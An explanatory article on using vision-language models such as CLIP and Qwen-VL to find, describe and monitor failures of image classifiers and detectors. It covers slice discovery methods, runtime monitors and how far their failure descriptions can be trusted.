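# Using vision-language models to debug and monitor vision networks

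## What do debugging and monitoring a vision network involve, and where does a vision-language model come in?

A vision network is a neural network that takes in an image and predicts something about it, such as what kind of object a photograph shows or whether an X-ray shows a disease. Debugging the network means finding out where it goes wrong and why. Monitoring it means checking it during use and raising an alarm when its output is probably wrong. Engineers have long done both using statistics on the network's outputs and internal signals. More recently, they have also used a second model, a vision-language model (VLM), which is trained on images together with text and can relate the two. A VLM is useful because it can describe a failure in words. Here, "target network" means the network being debugged or monitored, not the VLM.

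A good overall score can hide a network's failures. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a chest X-ray network that looks for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Its AUC was 0.87, which closely matched the published figure for this kind of network. (AUC is the probability that the network scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) A radiologist then went through the errors by eye and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one, who were untreated and whose lives were still at risk. The network had apparently learned to spot the treatment as much as the disease, but this barely lowered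 the overall score because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain.

### Debugging and monitoring

The radiologist was debugging. This work happens offline, on held-out images whose correct labels are known, and it can take weeks. The aim is to find the cause of the failures by working out what they have in common, which part of the network produces them, and what to change. Debugging also examines errors in groups, because the radiologist would have learned very little from a single missed pneumothorax.

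A runtime monitor must assess a network on one input at a time, without a label and within a time limit. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) divides this process into steps. An instrument measures the running system, and the monitor compares the measurement with a criterion and returns a verdict, which can trigger a fallback such as an alert or a handover to a person. Because the correct answer is unknown at runtime, the measurement has to be a proxy for correctness.

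Even thorough testing beforehand can miss failures, they argue, because held-out test images usually resemble the training images more than the images the system will meet in use. For ordinary software, a partial remedy is to run the program on many generated inputs. Doing the same for images would require a generator that covers everything a camera might plausibly see, which is about as hard to build as a network that never fails.

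Cars already carry monitors of this kind, and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating one that may not work. Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving, relies only on cameras, and a "degradation detection system" is supposed to detect when the cameras see poorly and warn the driver. NHTSA escalated its investigation in March 2026. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes in conditions such as glare and airborne dust in which the system did not detect the problem, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. In some of them it had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency was still collecting evidence in July, when its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) put the number of crashes under investigation at nine and noted that the drivers may not have known that anything was impaired.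 Unlike debugging, monitoring can fail by detecting a problem correctly but too late for the driver to act.

### Encoder, head and embedding

Splitting the target network into two parts makes it easier to see what a VLM can add. The encoder turns the pixels into a list of numbers, the embedding, and the head turns the embedding into a prediction. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) studies a ResNet18, a fairly small image classifier, that sorts pictures into ten classes such as truck, cat and ship. Its encoder produces 512 numbers per image. Its head is a single linear layer that uses them to compute a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

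An error can start in either part of the network. The embedding of a truck may contain no information about wheels, or it may contain that information and the head still maps it to the wrong class. Nobody can tell which by looking at the embedding, because its 512 numbers have no readable meaning.

### Contrastive vision-language models

A contrastive VLM makes image embeddings comparable with sentences. The best-known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors in the same space.

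Training works in batches. For a batch of 1,000 images and their captions, the encoders produce 1,000 image vectors and 1,000 caption vectors, which give a table of a million similarity scores. Only the 1,000 scores on the diagonal belong to true pairs. For each image, a softmax function converts its row of scores into probabilities that sum to one, and training adjusts the encoders to raise the probability of the true caption. The same process is applied to each column, which compares one caption with all the images. As *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) points out, this makes the result depend on batch size, since larger batches supply more wrong captions to push away. A later variant, SigLIP, avoids normalising across the whole batch by classifying each image-caption pair separately as a match or not.

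The usual similarity score is cosine similarity, which measures whether two vectors point the same way:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom divides out their lengths. A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle, −1 opposite directions. Suppose, with three numbers instead of several hundred, that an image has the embedding (4, 3, 0), whose length is 5, and that there are two candidate captions:

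| Caption | Embedding | Length | Product with the image | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "An image of a truck" | (3, 4, 0) | 5 | 12 + 12 + 0 = 24 | 24 / 25 = 0.96 |
| "An image of a cat" | (0, 3, 4) | 5 | 0 + 9 + 0 = 9 | 9 / 25 = 0.36 |

The truck caption scores highest, so the prediction is "truck". This is zero-shot classification, in which the VLM sorts images into classes it wasn't specifically trained on, because a caption is enough to define a class. For debugging, it is more useful to replace class names with concepts, which are properties a person can name. An image of a truck should score higher for "metallic" than for "ears", and Hu and colleagues base their whole analysis on such comparisons.

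Picking the caption with the highest score always gives an answer, even if the picture shows a teapot and neither caption fits. Checking whether something is present at all requires a cut-off. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) uses one for an experimental NASA rover that has to follow a path to a traffic cone. The statement that the rover has met the cone counts as true when CLIP's similarity score exceeds 0.4. Someone has to choose that number, and a good cut-off for one concept may be a bad one for another.

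### Generative vision-language models

A generative VLM takes an image and a question and writes an answer. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL has a typical design. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), it consists of a vision encoder, a large language model, and a small "merger" between them that compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one vector of the size the language model uses. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the next step for the preceding generation, Qwen2.5-VL, in which the image vectors go into the language model's context as if they were word embeddings. The language model then produces its answer piece by piece, using both the image and the question.

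A contrastive VLM scores a sentence it is given, while a generative VLM writes the sentence itself. This makes generative VLMs far more flexible, but usually slower and more expensive to run. They can also hallucinate, producing fluent statements that the image doesn't support. The two kinds are still closely related, because generative VLMs most often use encoders with CLIP-style training. Qwen3-VL's encoder, for example, started out as SigLIP-2.

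### What monitors used before

The oldest monitor, which also takes the least computation, uses the network's own confidence, usually its highest class probability. If the confidence falls below a threshold, the monitor flags the prediction as unreliable. Surprisingly, this simple baseline performed best overall in a large comparison of methods for catching classification errors, reported by Jaeger, Lüth and Klein (2022) in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*.

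In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) define a silent failure as a wrong prediction with a high confidence score, which means the score fails to flag the error. They tested nine confidence measures on four kinds of medical image, and none reliably prevented silent failures. Their main metric is roughly the error rate among the predictions that remain as one discards the least confident ones step by step, averaged over the steps. The most striking results were for skin lesions, where this metric for plain confidence was about 0.5% on lesions like those in the training data and 49% on lesion subtypes that the classifier had not trained on.

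Confidence is also limited in object detection, because an object the network misses may have no score at all. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tried to predict which frames contained a missed road user from the confidence of CenterPoint, a detector. CenterPoint uses laser scans instead of camera images, but the problem is the same. The AUC was 0.436, worse than chance. Their explanation is that frames with misses tend to be crowded, and a crowded frame usually contains at least one easy object with a high score.

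Other monitors use the network's activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. One method records which values accompany correct predictions and flags departures from them. Another trains a small model to recognise errors from the activations. Yatbaz and colleagues trained such a model on summaries of CenterPoint's activations over several frames and reached an AUC of 0.704, a real but weak signal.

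A third family of methods checks whether the input is unlike the training data, without examining the network's behaviour. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a simple version for a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. It measures four properties of each image, including brightness and saturation, and raises a flag if any lies outside the usual range of the training images. They stress that an unusual input is not the same as an error, since a network may handle an odd image well and fail on an ordinary one. In the pneumothorax case, a chest film without a drain is ordinary, so a detector of unusual inputs would probably not have flagged it.

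None of these methods gives a reason in words. An engineer can't tell what to fix, or a driver what to look out for, from a confidence of 0.3 or an odd value in channel 87. Dario and colleagues call rules about neuron values opaque and uninformative for system safety. They do describe one type of monitor with readable reasons, which checks written operating limits, such as whether the aircraft is within the permitted angles of approach. But it covers only the conditions that somebody anticipated and has a sensor for.

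### Where the vision-language model comes in

A VLM can take three roles here. The first is to describe failures after they happen. In the X-ray study, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic method, which clustered the pneumothorax cases by their embeddings and picked out a cluster with many errors and one with few. Drains were present in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one. The clusters therefore differed in the relevant feature, but the method gave no description of the difference, so a person still had to look at the films and think of drains. Slice discovery with a VLM tries to automate that last step by producing a phrase such as "no chest drain" for a group of failures.

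A VLM can also help engineers inspect the target network's internal representations. Hu and colleagues learn a map from the ResNet18's embeddings to CLIP's space, where cosine similarity can be used to compare them with words. Mavridou and colleagues describe how an engineer can use such a tool to check whether a network that predicts "truck" also represents "metallic" and "rectangular". The aim is to find out what the target network represents, so the VLM's own output for the image is only a reference point.

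In the third role, the VLM judges the system as it runs. For example, *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a robotics paper, gives recent camera frames to a generative VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, and asks whether the robot is in a failure state at the latest frame. The VLM must answer with a 0 or 1 and a short reason. The right answer depends on what the robot is meant to be doing, since letting go of a cup may be a failure or the end of the task. *OLED* (2026) notes that a monitor must decide whether a deviation matters for the current instruction and whether it might be a legitimate intermediate state.

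The first two roles belong mainly to debugging and the third to monitoring, though a VLM used as a lens can also work at runtime if it is fast enough. In every role the VLM can make mistakes too, so its alarms need scoring like those of any other detector.

### Recall, false alarm rate and precision

Three metrics measure how well a monitor's alarms match real failures. Recall is the share of real failures the monitor flags. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs it flags (some authors report specificity, which is one minus this rate). Precision is the share of alarms that correspond to real failures. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both recall and the false alarm rate, so either one is of little use without the other.

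Precision depends on something outside the monitor, namely how often the target network fails. Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, R the recall and F the false alarm rate. Out of all outputs, a share p × R is wrong and flagged, and a share (1 − p) × F is correct and flagged. Hence:

precision = (p × R) / (p × R + (1 − p) × F)

The share of a monitor's alarms that are justified depends on how often the network is wrong. A monitor with 95% recall and a 5% false alarm rate would be excellent by the standards of this field. If one output in ten is wrong, 68% of that monitor's alarms are justified, but if one in a thousand is wrong, fewer than 2% are.

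Real figures can be much worse. In the experiment by Yatbaz and colleagues, 15.25% of the test frames contained a missed object. When set to catch 95% of those frames, their best monitor had a false alarm rate of 75.9%. The formula gives a precision of about 18%, so a frame that triggers an alarm is only slightly more likely to contain a missed object than any frame picked at random. At 50% recall, the false alarm rate falls to 23.9% and precision rises to about 27%, but the monitor misses half the failures.

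A monitor's error rate also depends on what counts as one output. The robot monitor in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* marks a whole run as failed if the VLM answers "1" at any step. With a false alarm rate of 1% per step and independent errors, a faultless run of 100 steps would have a 63% chance of setting off the alarm. The true figure would probably be lower because errors on neighbouring frames tend to occur together, but a rate per frame still can't be compared directly with a rate per run.

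## How are groups of failures found and put into words?

Slice discovery automates the search for what many errors have in common, which the radiologist did by eye with the missed pneumothorax cases. A slice is a group of images that share a property a person can name, such as stop signs in snow. The slices useful for debugging are those where the target network does much worse than usual.

Most methods turn each image into an embedding, group the images so that errors of the same kind end up together, and then look for a sentence that fits each group. A contrastive VLM such as CLIP can both compute the embeddings and match the groups with sentences.

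### Clusters that take errors into account

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, were the first to describe the discovered groups in words.

Ordinary clustering groups images that look alike, whether or not the network gets them right. Domino instead fits a mixture model, which assumes that each image comes from one of several hidden groups. Each group has its own region of CLIP's embedding space, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predictions. The fitting procedure looks for the groups that make the observed data most probable, which means maximising

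Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(group j) × P(embedding i | group j) × [P(label i | group j) × P(prediction i | group j)]^γ

where i runs over the images and j over the groups. The exponent γ controls how much the errors count. At γ = 0 the labels and predictions drop out, leaving plain clustering by appearance. At a very high γ the groups mostly reflect which class the network confused with which, whatever the images look like. In between, a bird detector that raises false alarms on empty skies should yield a group whose images show sky, whose true label is "no bird" and whose prediction is "bird".

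The next step is to describe the group. Its average embedding is a poor guide, because a group of misclassified cats lies closest to the phrase "a cat". Domino therefore subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class and compares the remainder with a prepared list of phrases:

score(phrase) = phrase embedding · (group average − class average)

The phrase with the highest score becomes the description.

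The researchers tested Domino on 1,235 settings built from photographs, chest X-rays and EEG recordings. In each setting, a real or simulated network did worse on a known slice, which was rare in the training data, lacked a feature that usually went with the class, or had many wrong labels. Domino correctly identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. When describing slices of photographs, it ranked the slice's name or a synonym first out of thousands of phrases for 35% of the rare slices, 41% of those that lacked the usual feature and 39% of those with wrong labels.

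Eyuboglu and colleagues measured success by Precision@10, the share of a discovered group's ten clearest members that belong to the known slice. In a test with trained networks and photographs, CLIP's embeddings beat the target network's own activations by nearly 15 points, but did no better than those of BiT, a network trained on images alone. This suggests that the grouping in this test benefited from a good general-purpose embedding, and that CLIP's link to text mattered only for describing the groups.

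### Failures as directions

*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) represents failures as directions in CLIP's embedding space instead of clusters. For each class, a linear support vector machine (SVM) is trained on the CLIP embeddings of held-out images to predict whether the target network classifies an image correctly. The SVM fits a flat boundary between the correctly classified images and the misclassified ones. The failure direction is perpendicular to this boundary, and the further an image lies along it, the harder the image should be for the network.

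Using CLIP's embeddings avoids relying on the target network's own, which may be misleading. For example, if a network that predicts age was trained on only a few photographs of older women and memorised them, it may embed new photographs of older women differently from those it memorised, so the errors no longer share a direction in its embedding space.

Captions can lie along the direction too. Let r be the embedding of a general caption such as "a photo of a person", and c the embedding of a more specific one, "a photo of a person with a moustache". The SVM scores the normalised difference

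(c − r) / |c − r|

which isolates what the moustache adds. Captions at one end of the direction describe hard images, and captions at the other end describe easy ones.

In a test on celebrity faces, the researchers trained a network to distinguish old people from young people, using data in which most old people were men and most young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the images but 89% of those the SVM flagged as errors. In another test, they removed most examples of one subclass from each of 20 broader classes, such as most beavers from "aquatic mammals". The method ranked the caption naming the missing subclass as the hardest for 80% of the classes. But this task is easier than Domino's because there were only five subclasses to choose from.

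If the SVM's flat boundary can't predict errors on held-out images, the class probably has no single consistent failure. Each class gets only one boundary, so the method captures only the most prominent failure in that class. Jain and colleagues leave separating several failures within a class to future work.

Their chest X-ray experiment shows how much interpretation can be left to people. The network's task was to detect effusion, or fluid around the lungs. Among patients without effusion, the SVM flagged films that were blurrier and dimmer than the rest, and the researchers worked out that many were front-to-back films, which hospitals can take of patients too ill to stand. Front-to-back films made up 38% of the films without effusion and 60% of those the SVM flagged.

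### What counts as a failure description

These early methods treated the sentence as a by-product and mostly judged it by inspection. Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *What could go wrong?*, made it the object of study, under the name language-based error explainability. Their definition starts from a set of images, a target network and a long list of sentences. For each sentence s, take the images it fits and compute the network's average performance on them, ω(s). The sentence describes a failure if

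ω(s) < ω(all) − β

where ω(all) is the average over all the images and β is a margin chosen by the user. By default, β is one fifth of the standard deviation of performance across the images.

Suppose a network scores 0.60 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so β is 0.03. If it scores 0.48 on images that fit "taken at night" and 0.58 on images that fit "taken in foggy weather", only the first sentence counts, because the score in fog is only 0.02 below average. A larger β keeps only the more severe failures.

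The definition suits any task with a score per image, including semantic segmentation, where the network assigns a class to every pixel. Because the definition concerns averages, a description can meet it without identifying the cause of the failures. For example, "with a tram on the road" could qualify merely because most trams in the dataset appear at night.

Each sentence must also be matched to the images it fits. Where the datasets had no suitable annotations, Csurka and colleagues asked two generative VLMs, LLaVA and OFA, a yes-or-no question about each image and counted the sentence as fitting only if both answered yes. On one dataset with human annotations, the combined answers were right 83% of the time but missed 62% of the true fits. Some of the failure descriptions counted as correct in their experiments may therefore be wrong. Both VLMs are much weaker than the best models of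 late 2026, so the same procedure would probably be more accurate today.

### Contrasting hard images with easy ones

Applying the definition directly requires labels to measure how well the network did. Csurka and colleagues propose a search method that can work without labels. It splits the images by the entropy of the network's output, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes. The method counts images with entropy clearly above average as "hard" and those with entropy clearly below average as "easy", and leaves out the rest.

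It then clusters the hard and easy images separately in the embedding space of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and pairs each hard cluster with its nearest easy one. Neighbouring clusters should have similar content, so the differences between them may help explain why the hard images are hard. For example, if the hard cluster shows a town in the rain and the easy one shows a similar town in dry weather, comparing them should identify rain as the difference.

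There are four ways to pick the sentences:

- TopS takes the sentences most similar to the hard cluster, without any contrast.
- SetDiff removes every sentence that also fits the easy cluster and takes the most similar of the rest.
- PDiff takes the sentences whose similarity rises most from the easy cluster to the hard one.
- FPDiff does the same, but only considers sentences that fit the hard cluster.

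A sentence fits a cluster if its cosine similarity to the cluster's average embedding exceeds 0.25. That sounds low, but the average similarity between images and sentences in these experiments was only about 0.17. Here is an example with invented scores, in which each method may pick one sentence:

| Sentence | Similarity to hard cluster | Similarity to easy cluster | Difference | Picked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
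| "a city street" | 0.32 | 0.33 | −0.01 | TopS |
| "taken in rainy weather" | 0.31 | 0.26 | +0.05 | FPDiff |
| "with reflections on the road" | 0.27 | 0.23 | +0.04 | SetDiff |
| "a harbour" | 0.19 | 0.11 | +0.08 | PDiff |

TopS picks an accurate sentence that is unrelated to the failure. PDiff picks "a harbour", whose score rises most from the easy cluster to the hard one, though it describes neither. This may be because wet streets look a little more like water than dry ones. FPDiff avoids this mistake by requiring the sentence to fit the hard cluster. SetDiff misses the rain because a few easy images show drizzle, which lifts the sentence about rain just above the cut-off for the easy cluster.

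In the experiments, each method picked three sentences per cluster. One target network was a ConvNeXt segmentation model trained on images of European streets in clear daylight. The researchers tested it on WildDash 2 (difficult road scenes), IDD (Indian roads) and ACDC (fog, rain, snow and night). They also tested ResNet-50 classifiers with planted biases. FPDiff was best or nearly best on WildDash 2 and the planted biases, but no method clearly won on IDD or ACDC.

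On ACDC, the segmentation network did worse at night, and TopS found the sentence "taken at night". The three contrasting methods missed it because the nearest easy clusters also contained night images, so the darkness cancelled out. They often picked fog or rain instead, which were visible in the images but didn't lower performance enough to pass the margin. The definition compares a sentence with the whole dataset, but these methods compare a cluster with one neighbour, so they can miss a failure that affects both.

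The contrasting methods had missed night partly because the images were split by entropy, a measure of the network's uncertainty. When Csurka and colleagues used labels to split the images by actual segmentation quality instead, the methods identified night as a failure condition. Presumably the network had been confident about some night images that it segmented badly, which would make them silent failures. However, with the labelled split, the methods missed motion blur and underexposure, which they had found with the entropy split.

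The results also depend on the list of candidate sentences. For road scenes, the researchers wrote 148 sentences by hand and had GPT-3.5 write most of a second list of 1,016. A similar share of the sentences picked from each list described real failures. But the longer list contained many near-duplicates, such as "enigmatic night" and "miraculous midnight", and some useless entries, such as "pajama weather". With only three picks per cluster, the methods recovered a much smaller share of the longer list's failure descriptions.

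### Letting language models propose the failures

Embedding whole images works less well for object detectors. If a detector misses one of twenty objects in a street scene, the embedding mostly reflects the other nineteen. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order of the steps for detectors. A language model first proposes what might go wrong, and a generative VLM then checks each proposal against individual regions of the images.

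The proposals, or hypotheses, come from two sources. Gemini-2.5-Pro reads a description of the task and lists conditions that could cause errors, such as "bicycle at night". A VLM also captions regions from a sample of the images, and a language model turns recurring properties in the captions into further hypotheses.

To check a hypothesis, Qwen2.5-VL-7B receives the coordinates of a region and must answer whether the region matches, yes or no. The method doesn't use the answer itself but the logits, the raw scores that the VLM assigns to the two words:

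match = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

With logits of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the match is 0.88. In a small comparison, using the logits gave an average precision of 0.47, while asking the VLM for a number directly gave 0.23.

To pass, a hypothesis needs a high error rate among matching regions, and the errors must also become more frequent as the match gets stronger. If people standing in front of bicycles cause errors, the detector should fail more often the more clearly a region fits "bicycle partially occluded by a person". To test this, the method sorts the regions with a match above 0.5, slides a window along them and fits a line to error against match in each window. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2.

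A hypothesis needs only one steep window to pass, and a window may contain as few as five regions, so some hypotheses could pass by chance. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter test based on rank correlation and statistical significance. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.78 instead of 0.77, so chance slopes seem to have had little effect on the results on their benchmark.

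### The GESD benchmark

The benchmark, GESD, is itself a contribution, because earlier benchmarks mostly concerned whole images with planted biases. It contains over 12,000 images from public collections of everyday scenes, road traffic and faces. The errors come from running four detectors (YOLO, Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and DETR) and one segmentation network, Mask R-CNN, on these images. Three computer vision researchers used the errors to define 42 slices, such as dumpsters that a detector mistakes for trucks. Half of the slices are for detection and half for segmentation. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to slices.

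On the detection slices, GH-ESD reached a Precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the strongest competitor, HiBug2. HiBug2 gives each object tags, such as its size or the lighting, and searches for combinations of tags with many errors. Tags are poor at describing relations, since "bicycle" plus "occluded" doesn't specify what is in front of the bicycle. Tag combinations also multiply quickly. HiBug2 returned 3,666 slices, which is a lot for an engineer to read, while GH-ESD returned 102. When both methods used Gemini and only the top five images per slice were counted, their scores were nearly the same, at 0.78 and 0.77. On the segmentation slices, GH-ESD scored 0.805.

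These figures are probably higher than an engineer would see in practice. The researchers replaced the network's prediction with the correct answer wherever an error belonged to none of the 42 slices. This makes scoring cleaner, but it removes the miscellaneous errors that make real slices hard to spot.

Precision@10 also measures only whether the images are correct, so a group can score well with a misleading description. For people inside cars whom the detectors missed, the best match was "out of focus person", and nine of the ten images were correct. An engineer who relied on that description would work on blur rather than on detecting people inside cars.

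The score also depended on where the hypotheses came from. Those that Gemini wrote from the task description alone scored 0.62, those from the captions alone 0.21, and both together 0.73. Most of the success thus came from failures that a language model could guess without seeing any images. LADDER, another method from 2025, also uses a language model to form hypotheses and then repairs the classifier.

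Choosing a VLM for the checking means trading quality against speed. On a classification benchmark with strong planted biases, SigLIP scored 0.51 and took 0.1 seconds per 1,000 images, not counting the embedding step. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.69 and took 10 seconds, while GPT-4o scored 0.71 and took five minutes. All three models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Work from 2026

In every method so far, the descriptions come from a second model, which has no access to how the target network reaches its prediction. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *CB-SLICE* that such descriptions can mislead, and their method uses no VLM descriptions. It requires a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named concepts, such as a bird's size, and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE clusters the misclassified images by the network's own concept scores,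 then names the concepts that, if changed, would most affect which cluster an image belongs to.

One example comes from Waterbirds, a standard test set in which researchers pasted land birds and water birds onto backgrounds of land and water. The network classified about 80% of the land birds on water correctly, even though "land birds on water" is the usual description of its failures. In one of the failing groups, CB-SLICE found that the network wrongly predicted "medium size", which in this dataset is a property of mostly water birds. The background explained part of the failure, but a VLM that describes only what the images show would probably have identified nothing else.

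On Waterbirds, with one type of concept bottleneck model, CB-SLICE reached a Precision@10 of 0.83, compared with 0.62 for Domino and 0.25 for HiBug2. Such scores depend heavily on the set-up. For ordinary networks on the same dataset, Konforti and colleagues measured 0.53 for Domino, while Zhang and colleagues list 1.00, taken from earlier work. Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training set, where birds on the "wrong" background are rare, and this may explain much of the gap. Failures are often rare in real data too, so 0.53 is probably the better guide to how Domino would perform in practice.

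The words used to describe a group of failures can also come from patients' records. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) runs Domino's mixture model on embeddings of chest X-rays, radiology reports and metadata such as the viewing position. For the description, it looks for words that are more frequent in the records of misclassified patients than in those of correctly classified patients with the same label, so it doesn't need a prepared list of phrases.

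The method was tested on ResNet-18 classifiers with planted failures. In one case, the training data linked tubes and other devices with the absence of pneumothorax, the reverse of the chest drain problem. The method produced words such as "tube" and "line", and adding metadata to the images raised Precision@10 from 0.57 to 0.64. In another case, the classifier had seen few side views of patients with enlarged hearts. Metadata alone scored 0.91, which is unsurprising because the metadata record the view. Wrong labels in the training data were harder, and images alone scored 0.67, no better than a baseline that didn't look for slices.

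Some of the words still need an expert to interpret them. For the wrong labels, the most distinctive word was "portable", which suggests front-to-back films only to someone who knows how hospitals use portable machines. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinicians may still find the groups from slice discovery hard to interpret, and it ties its own groups to interpretable properties from the start. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) instead describes each group of chest X-rays after finding it, using a profile of the group's metadata.

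### What each method needs and what it can miss

Every method can only find failures that its inputs allow it to express:

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | Labels and a list of phrases | Failures that no phrase on the list describes |
| Failure directions | Labels and candidate captions | A second failure in the same class |
| Csurka and colleagues' method | A list of sentences, but no labels | Failures missing from the list and, without labels, confident errors |
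| Methods that caption the misclassified images | Labels and a captioner | Details that captions leave out |
| GH-ESD | Labelled objects, a language model and a generative VLM | Failures that neither the language model nor the captions suggest |
| CB-SLICE | A concept bottleneck model and concept labels | Failures that involve other concepts |
| Liu and colleagues' method | Labels, plus reports or metadata | Properties that nobody wrote down |

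Several of these methods would struggle with the pneumothorax case, because the failing X-rays were the ones without a drain. Captions mostly mention what is in a picture, so few would note that a drain is absent. Liu and colleagues count words and favour those that are more frequent among the errors, but "tube" would be less frequent there. A failure direction might do better because it can also be used to describe the easy cases. That description could be "a chest X-ray with a drain", from which a doctor could infer that the model fails on X-rays without one.

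A failure can also stay hidden because the dataset contains too few examples of it. Better wording doesn't help with this, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like theirs may give engineers a false sense of security. One way around this is to make new images. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) gives an AI agent tools to find the images on which a classifier is most confident, edit them according to an instruction, generate new ones and measure how the confidence changes. The agent can test a suspicion, for example that a classifier relies on the background, even if the dataset has no suitable photographs. However, an instruction to change the background may also alter the object, which makes the test less reliable.

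## How often are the descriptions correct, and how can they be tested?

A failure description can fit all the images it came from and still be wrong about the network. A group of images is coherent if one description fits most of them, but the description is correct only if the network underperforms in general on images that fit it. Suppose a slice discovery method returns twenty photographs of giraffes, most of which the target network missed, and nearly all twenty show a fence. The group is coherent because "giraffes behind a fence" fits it, but the description is wrong if the network does no worse on giraffes behind fences once those outside the group are counted.

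The descriptions need to be correct because engineers act on them. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car company that believes its detector misses stop signs in snow. The company might collect more images of snow or delay its launch in snowy regions. If the belief is false, that effort is wasted, and retraining on snow could make the detector worse elsewhere.

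### A test with people

Johnson and colleagues ran a user study to measure how often such beliefs are correct. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to recognise objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, without deliberately introducing any failures. They then collected groups of photographs in which the network often missed a particular type of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis or broccoli.

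The groups came from three sources, with 20 from each: Domino, PlaneSpot and a baseline. PlaneSpot is similar to Domino but uses the target network's own activations and confidence instead of CLIP. The baseline drew misclassified images at random.

Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 images and did not know which source a group came from. For each group, a student wrote one hypothesis about where the network underperforms, marked the images that fit it and rated how hard the group was to describe. This produced 180 hypotheses, three per group.

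To test a hypothesis, the researchers needed a sample of images that fit it. CLIP ranked the photographs by their similarity to the hypothesis, and the researchers looked through the top of the ranking and kept up to 40 that really matched. They counted the hypothesis as correct if

accuracy on the object class − accuracy on the matching images > 0.2

A hypothesis counted as correct if, on images that matched it, the network found the object at least 20 percentage points less often than usual. Fewer than 15 matching images were found for 44 of the hypotheses, which left 136 to test. Of these, 70 (51%) were correct.

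| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Images that fit the hypothesis, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino clearly helped more than random errors did. PlaneSpot's advantage over random errors was not statistically significant, and Domino's advantage over PlaneSpot narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Students found the groups from both methods easier to describe than random errors. PlaneSpot's groups were just as coherent as Domino's, but half of the hypotheses they led to were wrong.

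Coherence, the number of images in a group that fit a hypothesis, did not predict whether the hypothesis was correct. Its correlation with the size of the performance gap was 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. When at least 15 of the 20 images fit, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from Domino and PlaneSpot.

The students often disagreed, too. The three who saw each group wrote equivalent hypotheses for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. In one case of agreement, all three wrote that the network performs poorly on images of broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, all three hypotheses were different. Agreement may have been even lower, because the researchers treated two hypotheses as equivalent if just one of two annotators thought they were.

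The figure of 51% depends on how one finds the matching images. CLIP seems to favour clear, unobstructed views. The network found the broccoli in 88% of the 100 images closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli images. Johnson and colleagues therefore compared each CLIP sample with another CLIP sample instead of the whole class. When they used the whole class, the share of correct hypotheses fell to 37%. When they also ranked images by how much better they fit the hypothesis than the plain class name, it rose to 68%. Domino's share ranged from 53% to 89%. The three sources ranked in the same order each time, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

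### Why a sample of errors misleads

Slice discovery methods look for groups with many errors, and this is what makes their output misleading. Take 1,000 photographs of giraffes, of which the network misses 20%, and suppose that fences make no difference:

| | Missed | Found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giraffes behind a fence | 60 | 240 | 80% |
| Other giraffes | 140 | 560 | 80% |
| The 20 fenced giraffes in the group | 15 | 5 | 25% |

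A method that favors errors can easily form a group from 15 of the 60 giraffes behind fences that the network missed and only five of the 240 that it found. A user who sees fences in every photograph and an accuracy of 25% will naturally conclude that fences cause the errors. Nothing in the group can correct this conclusion, because the method left out the other 235 photographs in which the network found a giraffe behind a fence.

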